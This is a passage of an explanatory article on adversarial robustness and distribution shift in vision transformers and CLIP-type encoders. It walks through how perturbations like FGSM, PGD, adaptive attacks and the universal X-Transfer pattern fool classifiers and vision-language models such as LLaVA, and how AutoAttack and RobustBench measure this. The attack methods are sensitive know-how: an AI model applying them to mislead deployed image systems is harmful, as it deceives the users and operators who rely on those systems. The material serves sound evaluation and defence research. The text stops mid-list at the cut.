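# Adversarial robustness and distribution shift in vision transformers and vision-language encoders

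## How vision transformers and vision-language encoders read an image

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and relates the vectors through self-attention. A vision-language encoder pairs an image network, now usually a ViT, with a text network. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get nearby vectors in a shared space. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Most AI systems that answer questions about images process them with this kind of encoder.

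Vision transformers and vision-language encoders fail in two well-studied ways. An attacker can make a network output a wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same picture. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. A network can also lose accuracy without an attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between the new images and its training data. Both failures arise somewhere in the arithmetic between the pixels and the output, which is short enough to follow step by step.

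### One image through a ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. Their ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with 16×16-pixel patches. It has 12 layers, vectors 768 numbers long and 86 million parameters.

ViT-B/16 divides an image into square patches 16 pixels on a side. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels yields $224 \times 224 / 16^2 = 196$ patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network flattens these into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch's embedding, which also has 768 numbers. The two lengths happen to match in the Base model, but ViT-L/16 maps the same 768 numbers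 to 1,024. The embedded patch is now a token, the same kind of object that a language model makes from a piece of a word.

Vision transformers use patches to reduce computation. Self-attention compares every element with every other, which would take about 2.5 billion comparisons each time for the 50,176 pixels of this photo, but takes fewer than 40,000 for its patches.

Before the first layer, the network adds an extra learned vector, the class token, to the start of the sequence, bringing it to 197 tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and is used to collect information about the whole. The network also adds a learned position embedding to every token, since self-attention by itself does not account for the order of the patches. These embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby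 patches had similar position embeddings, and the pattern of similarities reflected the rows and columns of the grid.

Then come the 12 layers, each with a self-attention step followed by a small two-layer network (an MLP) that processes every token on its own. The attention formula dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Learned matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all 197 tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

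$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is a 197 by 197 table of scores, which are high where one token's query points the same way as another token's key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of its row, so each row becomes 197 positive weights that add to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' values. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations ("heads") in parallel in every layer, each on vectors 64 numbers long, and another matrix combines the results into 768 numbers per token.

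The output of attention does not replace the token. The network adds it to what was there before, and does the same with the output of the MLP:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

$z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for the 12 attention heads together, and LN for a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a steady range. After the last layer, the class token is rescaled once more to give the embedding of the image. A classifier multiplies this embedding by a final matrix to get a score for each class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A plain classifier discards the final values of the 196 patch tokens.

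Every step in this chain has a gradient, so one can compute how much a small change to any number along the way would change the output. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and use gradients to adjust the pixels instead.

### The contrast with convolution

A convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard design before the ViT, slides small filters across the image. It processes each patch with the same weights, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears (*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, 2021). Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. Self-attention can imitate a convolution but is not limited to doing so. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional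 Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. In the lowest layers of ViTs with large-scale training, they found that some heads attend close to their own patch and others attend across the whole image. In the highest layers, every head was global.

Whether ViTs learn local heads depends on their training data. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes) did not learn to attend locally in their lower layers, and also classified less accurately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a common family of CNNs. With 303 million training images, the ViTs outperformed the ResNets, and the largest ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet. Off-the-shelf ViTs and CNNs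 therefore often differ in training data as well as design, which complicates any claim that one design is more robust.

### CLIP's two encoders

The classifiers described so far have a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which uses text in place of this list. They trained an image encoder (a ResNet in some versions, a ViT in others) and a transformer text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet. A learned matrix for each encoder maps its output to a vector, with the same number of dimensions for images and text, and the model then scales each vector to length 1. The dot product of an image vector $x$ and a text vector $y$ is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

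Training proceeds in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Within a batch the model computes all $N^2$ similarities, about a billion, of which only $N$ belong to real pairs. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right).$$

The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than the other 32,767 captions, and the second is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than the other images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, but Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable above that, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01.

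Any feature that helps tell the right caption from the wrong ones will lower this loss, whether it is the shape of a dog, the lawn behind the dog or a word printed on its collar.

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate class, the model embeds the texts and the image, and the class whose text is most similar to the image is chosen. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images. The wording of the texts affects accuracy somewhat. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has a "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and the web captions CLIP learned from are rarely a single word. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the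 embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

A worked example shows how fine the distinctions are. Suppose a photo of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", 0.24 with "a photo of a wolf" and 0.20 with "a photo of a fox" (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 0.01 the scores are 28, 24 and 20. Their exponentials stand in the ratio $1 : e^{-4} : e^{-8}$, or about 1 : 0.0183 : 0.0003, and dividing each by the sum gives

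- dog: 98.2%
- wolf: 1.8%
- fox: 0.03%

That looks like near certainty, but it comes from a similarity lead of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The photo is 73.7 degrees from "dog" and 76.1 degrees from "wolf". Each additional 0.01 of lead multiplies the odds by $e$, roughly 2.7. If a change to the picture lowers its similarity to "dog" by 0.03 and raises its similarity to "wolf" by 0.03, the model gives wolf 88% and dog 12%. The temperature does not affect which label wins, but it turns small leads into large probabilities, so a confident output is poor evidence that the image is far from a change of label.

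The thin margins result from the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.15 over each of the 32,767 wrong captions already gives the right caption a probability of 99%, and widening the lead further hardly lowers the loss. Image and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions of the space, a "modality gap" that *BiCLIP* (2026) describes for both CLIP and its successor SigLIP, so even a perfect caption can have a similarity well below 1.

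### SigLIP, DINOv2 and the language model behind them

Later encoders mostly keep the ViT and change the training. SigLIP (Zhai, Mustafa et al., 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*) classifies each image-text pair in the batch as matching or not, so that no pair's probability depends on the rest of the batch. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023, *DINOv2*) trains on 142 million images without text. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs from a different crop of the same image or with some of the patches hidden. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. DINOv2 on its own has no text embeddings to compare an image with. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction, both used in DINOv2, to the SigLIP recipe, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

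To let a language model answer questions about an image, developers usually convert the encoder's image vectors into vectors that the model can process like word embeddings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model LLaVA by connecting CLIP's ViT-L/14 to the language model Vicuna through a single learned matrix $W$. LLaVA multiplies the encoder's patch tokens, $Z_v$, by this matrix to get $H_v = W Z_v$, a set of vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the next steps for a LLaVA model with 576 patches. The 576 converted vectors go in front of the embedded words of the question, and the language model processes them all as one sequence and writes its answer token by token.

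Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. First they trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen in both stages, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that processes the pixels.

Newer models vary how the encoder connects to the language model. In Qwen3-VL, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network merges each 2 by 2 square of patch vectors from a SigLIP 2 encoder into one token, and vectors from three depths of the encoder also feed into the first three layers of the language model. The developers froze the encoder only for the first stage of training and then trained everything together, so the encoder's weights no longer exactly match those of the public SigLIP 2. The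 *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the encoder processes 72 patches and the model pools them 3 by 3 into 8 tokens for the language model, each covering 48 by 48 pixels.

The choice of encoder affects a multimodal model's benchmark scores. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested different encoders in otherwise comparable systems. With the same language model and 224-pixel images, a SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 53.1 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for the original CLIP ViT-L/14. Training an encoder with text seems to help in itself. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learned slowly as the encoder in a multimodal model, and the developers chose a language-aligned encoder instead.

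Some recent designs drop the separate encoder and feed image patches into the language model through a single matrix. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that such models need more computation to reach the same loss on image data, at every scale they measured. They extrapolate that the gap closes at around $10^{22}$ operations, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses, though captioning and reading text in images require considerably more. In these designs, the language model does the encoding itself. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) locates this encoding in the early and middle layers of Gemma 4 12B, whose output depends strongly on the image tokens up to layer 22. Because learned weights still turn pixels into vectors, dropping the encoder does not by itself remove vulnerability to adversarial attacks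 or distribution shift.

### A faint pattern and a satellite photo

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial perturbation that an attacker can add to any photo. It is a single faint pattern that changes no colour value by more than 12 steps out of 255. Huang and colleagues searched for the pattern that makes the embedding of the altered photo as dissimilar as possible from that of the original, averaged over many photos and over a changing selection from up to 64 CLIP-type encoders. The pattern also misled encoders that were not used in the search, as well as vision-language models built on CLIP. In a second version, the search moves the embedding towards a text the attacker chooses, much as the dog drifted towards "wolf" above.

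Distribution shift can cause errors on images that no one has tampered with. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite photos and German traffic signs, which people without special training can sort quite well. CLIP's training data probably contained few captioned images like these. On the satellite dataset EuroSAT, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings, with one labelled example per class, did better than matching the images to text. The embeddings therefore held enough information to separate the classes more accurately, so at least part of the problem lay in matching images to text.

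## Adversarial perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that someone chose in order to make a model err, such as a faint pattern that misleads CLIP-type encoders. Camera noise is not adversarial, even when it alters the pixels far more, because nobody chose it for its effect on the model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

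$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range for an image. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a neural network, so the attack minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$. It made AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, classify randomly chosen photos as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

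In tests on handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Changes made against one network also worked on others. Those made against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise fooled it 0% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes fool a network without having access to it.

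Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for any change within that limit that succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let $g$ be a classifier that outputs a score $g_k$ for each class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

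$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad d(x,z)\le\epsilon,\qquad z\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here $d(x,z)$ is a distance between images and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The definition does not refer to human judgment, so it matches the intuitive idea only if researchers choose $d$ and $\epsilon$ such that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. Most image research limits the change with one of three norms. The budgets below are the ones *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used for photos of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values each.

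| Limit | What it caps | Budget | If spread over all values | If concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | the change to any single value | 4/255 | 4 steps of 255 each | still 4 steps per value |
| $L_2$ | the square root of the summed squared changes | 2 | 1.3 steps each | 4 values go from 0 to 1 |
| $L_1$ | the sum of the absolute changes | 75 | 0.13 of a step each | 75 values go from 0 to 1 |

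A patch limit instead lets the attacker change in any way the pixels in one small region of the photo, as a sticker would, but not the rest of the photo.

A model that resists changes limited by one norm may not resist those limited by another, so calling it "robust" means very little unless the threat model is named. Singh and colleagues trained a small ViT to resist $L_\infty$ changes. It classified 44.0% of test images correctly under an $L_\infty$ attack, 37.5% under $L_2$ and 15.1% under $L_1$.

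The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A query attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the predicted label. A transfer attacker makes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also fools the target.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one, such as "ostrich". If an encoder has no class list, the attacker can instead try to change the input's embedding.

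### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a model needs no exotic flaw to be vulnerable. Their argument starts from the simplest classifier there is, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta .$$

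An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ increases the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative weight. Each of the $n$ values then contributes $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its weight, so the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the mean absolute weight.

For a 224-pixel colour photo, $n = 150{,}528$. Take a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157. No single pixel value can move the score by more than about 0.00002 if the weights are all of similar size, but together they move it by

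$$0.0157\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\approx 2.4 .$$

Suppose the score is the "dog" logit minus the "wolf" logit. A score of 2 gives "dog" a probability of 88%. Lowering the score by 2.4 reduces that probability to about 40%, and the label changes to "wolf".

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 4/255, the score typically moves by $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 0.006. The attacker's changes move it nearly 400 times as far, though both look like equally faint noise.

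The same reasoning yields a very cheap attack on a real network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels and changes every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM images.

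The linear explanation holds for a linear model, but deep networks are not linear over the distances involved. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the boundaries between linear pieces along a line through the space of images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in random directions, and finds that the original image and its altered version lie on different pieces. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. Another result from Singh and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Testing at a higher resolution improved their models' accuracy under attack, even though it gives an $L_\infty$ attacker more values to change. The sum over many pixels still explains why small changes can matter, but it does not predict how vulnerable a given network will be. The networks'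 nonlinearity is also a good reason not to trust an attack that computes the gradient only once.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it the standard attack. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
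2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that label's probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, with the weights held fixed.
4. Move each value by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
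6. Repeat from step 2, typically for 20 to 100 rounds. The attack succeeds if the label changes.

In symbols, with $P$ for the correction in step 5,

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(g(x^{(k)}),c\big)\Big).$$

With a budget of 4 and a step size of 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 out of 255 rises to 121, 122, 123 and 124 if the gradient stays positive. It then stops, because the attack undoes any increase beyond the budget. The other 150,527 values are also changing, which may flip the sign of the gradient at this pixel and bring the value back down to 123. FGSM cannot make such corrections. For an $L_2$ limit, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its $L_2$ norm exceeds the limit.

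PGD can still miss adversarial perturbations that exist. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model's confidence is extremely high. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations whatever size is chosen, so running 1,000 iterations does not necessarily make the attack strong.

Multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant can make the gradient vanish. Suppose a classifier scores a photo 28 for dog, 24 for wolf and 20 for fox, and its designer multiplies all scores by 100. No image's label changes, but the probability of wolf falls to about $e^{-400}$, which is stored as zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack using cross-entropy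 lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while other attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound, because every image it flips is vulnerable but it may miss other vulnerable images. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far too low. Published robust accuracies are nearly always upper bounds, so a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

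Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choice of attack away from the people who propose the defence. It combines four attacks and has no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and it then resumes from the best image so far.
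- Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. It aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The basic form of the scale-free loss is the "difference of logits ratio". For a correctly classified image, it is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest, with a minus sign in front. Scores of 28, 24 and 20 give $-(28-24)/(28-20)=-0.5$, and multiplying all three by 100 gives the same result.

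AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of them. For the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts and found a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did.

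RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around this test. It fixes the $L_\infty$ budget at 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. Entrants must have a public paper and share their weights. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the resulting lower accuracy. It excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make attacks harder to run without removing the perturbations. They concede that the rule could bias the leaderboard, since some good defence might be random by design.

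For well-behaved models, AutoAttack lowers accuracy only slightly more than PGD does. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, evaluated on 1,000 ImageNet photos, had an accuracy of 74.7% on clean images, 52.2% under 100 steps of PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack.

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and the two do not always add up to 100%. This ViT labels 747 of the 1,000 photos correctly before the attack and 497 after it, so the attack flipped 250. That is a success rate of 33.5% among images the model originally labelled correctly, or 25.0% among all images. Some papers would report 50.3%, the share of images with a wrong label after the attack, which includes 253 that were wrong from the start. A targeted attack on the same model would have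 a lower success rate, because a flip to a wrong class other than the target would not count.

The same encoder can have very different robust accuracies under the same perturbation budget, depending on the task. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked the original CLIP ViT-L/14 with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. As a zero-shot classifier, it misclassified every image. When it served as the encoder of a LLaVA model that answers questions about pictures, the model still answered 57.6% correctly. Both tests counted only images that every compared model had handled correctly before the attack. The attack on LLaVA raised the loss on the correct answer, which does not always change the answer the model writes. Wang and colleagues rightly compare robust accuracies only within one task, so the 57.6% is not evidence that the language model corrects the encoder's errors.

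### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but a model's gradients are useless for finding them. An overconfident classifier can mask its gradients because they are zero, and a saturated softmax inside a ViT's attention layers can have a similar effect. In other cases the gradients are large but misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss of several such networks along the gradient direction. The loss rose sharply close to the original image and then fell again, so a one-step attack overshot the peak and landed where the loss was low.

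Gomes ran the same attacks on defended CIFAR-10 models. The figures are percentage accuracies at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The SPSA attack needs no gradients because it estimates a direction from the model's outputs.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD images (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Training on FGSM images (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
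| Gradient clipping during training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

The network trained on FGSM images is more accurate under FGSM than on clean photos, but it fails completely against PGD. It learned to mask its gradients without being designed to, because the training loss counted only errors under one-step attacks, and misleading gradients lower that loss just as effectively as real robustness does.

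Athalye and colleagues had earlier listed signs of gradient masking: attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, a larger budget does not lower accuracy, and an attack with no limit fails on some images, even though it could turn every image the same grey. Gomes adds another sign, a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones. No sign appears in every case. When Adversarial Interpolation is tested with FGSM, PGD and SPSA, the results agree to within three points. But doubling the budget to 16/255 lowers accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and accuracy is still 4% under PGD with no limit. AutoAttack shows that the real figure is at most 39%.

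AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, can also overestimate robustness. In 2020 Xiao and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. When the four attacks were run separately on it, FAB changed none of the model's correct predictions, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% with one loss and 32.3% with the other, and Square Attack, which does not use the model's weights, reduced it to 20.4%. Together they reduced it to 18.5%. An attacker with the weights should never do worse than one without them, so Croce and colleagues suspected that even 18.5% was too high. They ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

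Rerunning Square Attack was a simple adaptive attack, meaning one that the evaluator tailors to a specific defence. The right adaptation depends on why the standard attack failed. If the model rounds its inputs, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, the attacker can substitute a smooth function for the rounding when computing gradients. If the model has random components, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against a randomised defence by Yang and colleagues, and measured a robust accuracy of 26.3% instead of the reported 52.8%.

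No fixed set of attacks can cover every such trick in advance, since a new defence may fail in a new way. Adaptive attacks run by a defence's own designers are not enough either, since Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences whose papers already included them. The most trustworthy figures come from defences that outsiders have had the weights and the time to attack.

### Visible changes, altered labels and hard photos

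Under this definition, a perturbation that people can see still qualifies, as long as the picture shows the same thing. Invisibility is only a convenient way to guarantee that the label has not changed. Goodfellow and colleagues' budget of 0.25 puts obvious grey speckle on handwritten digits. People still read the digits easily, but the network misreads them. Stickers and strong colour shifts qualify for the same reason. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests each model against 60 norm-limited attacks, as well as colour shifts and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

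If a perturbation changes an image's true label, as when an attacker turns a 3 into a proper 7, the model is not wrong to change its output. The norms don't account for this because they measure changes in pixels, not meaning. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image uniformly mid-grey, so no classifier, human or machine, can do better than guessing. Budgets of 4/255 are far smaller, but a budget that is safe for most photos may still be too large for one whose label depends on a few faint pixels. If the model ignores a change to the true label there, it will be counted as robust even though its output is wrong.

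Photos that are hard to begin with, such as a dog in fog or the satellite images that CLIP handles badly, do not count as adversarial because they were not made by slightly changing an image the model classified correctly. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for images with added blur, noise or weather effects, and scores it by average accuracy because nobody is searching for the worst case. The distinction depends on whether someone searched for a failure near a correctly classified image, regardless of how unnatural the result looks.

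Reznik and colleagues studied images close to this line. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers label differently and with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. Then they showed 1,008 of these pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The design nearly guarantees this result, because on each picture one of the two models has to agree with the person and the other has to disagree, so the average is 50% whatever people choose. The results for 17 other robust models, which played no part in the search, are more informative. Those models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are not adversarial perturbations, since they were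 not made by changing an original image within a fixed budget. They show that a model can be stable under small changes to ordinary photos and still have category boundaries that differ from people's.

### Ranking models from their gradients

Testing a model with attacks is slow and covers only the threat model the evaluator chose. In 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed supplementing attacks with structural gradient alignment (SGA), a measure that doesn't require running any. It is based on the hypothesis that the gradients of robust models follow the shapes in an image, while those of fragile models are scattered.

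To compute the score, the evaluator shows the model an ordinary unlabelled photo and takes the gradient of the loss for the model's own answer. The evaluator keeps only the signs of the gradient, draws them as white, grey and black, and finds the edges in the resulting image. The evaluator then finds the edges in the photo in the same way and measures how well the two sets overlap, averaging the result over about ten photos. For a language model with an image encoder, the loss is computed over the whole written answer, so the method needs no list of classes.

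Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 models in four groups and checked how often it ordered a pair of models the same way as PGD did. SGA agreed on 83.7% of pairs on average, where chance would give 50%. This was 9.4 points more than the best of four older methods. When they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, agreement fell to 62.1%, so most of the signal lies in the spatial pattern. SGA's main advantage is speed. It scored 14 classifiers on ten photos each in 18 seconds on one processor, while AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for 1,000 photos on a single large model.

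The average overstates how well the method works on vision transformers and vision-language encoders. Agreement was highest, at 96% to 97%, in a group of 13 ResNets, of which 12 came from one family trained at four different budgets and one was undefended. Their accuracies under PGD range from 0% to 75%, which makes them easy to rank. Agreement was 77% to 80% among seven CLIP-type encoders and 70% to 76% among five LLaVA models with different encoders. Within groups of only plain ViTs it reached 78% to 91%, but only with the best settings found in hindsight. ViT gradients tend to break up along the patch grid, which disturbs a measure based on edges. Overall agreement rises to 97.8% when settings are chosen in hindsight for each batch of photos, but with 4,608 settings to choose from and only 120 ways to order five models, a close match could arise by chance.

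PGD ranks TeCoA4, an adversarially trained CLIP encoder, first of the seven, but SGA usually ranks it fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that SGA may measure a property that attacks don't, though a simpler possibility is that one of the two rankings is wrong. They ran PGD from a single start and had AutoAttack results only for the group of 14 classifiers, so the obvious next test is a stronger attack on TeCoA4.

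SGA ranks models but does not measure their robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues present it as a first screening before proper attacks. It could help a developer with hundreds of checkpoints decide which to attack first. Its greatest weakness is that it depends on the same gradients that masking corrupts. Nearly all of the 38 models came from ordinary adversarial training, and none was included as a known case of masking, so the study does not show what score a defence like that of Xiao and colleagues would get.

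## Distribution shift and how resistance to it is measured

Researchers measure resistance to distribution shift by testing a model on images from a different source than its training data and recording how much accuracy it loses. Unlike tests of adversarial robustness, this doesn't involve searching for a small change to an image that makes the model err.

To say how two sources differ, one can treat each as a probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over images $x$ and labels $y$. It factors in two ways:

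$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each image turns up, $p(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given image, $p(y)$ is how common each class is, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what images of a class look like. Three kinds of shift have names of their own:

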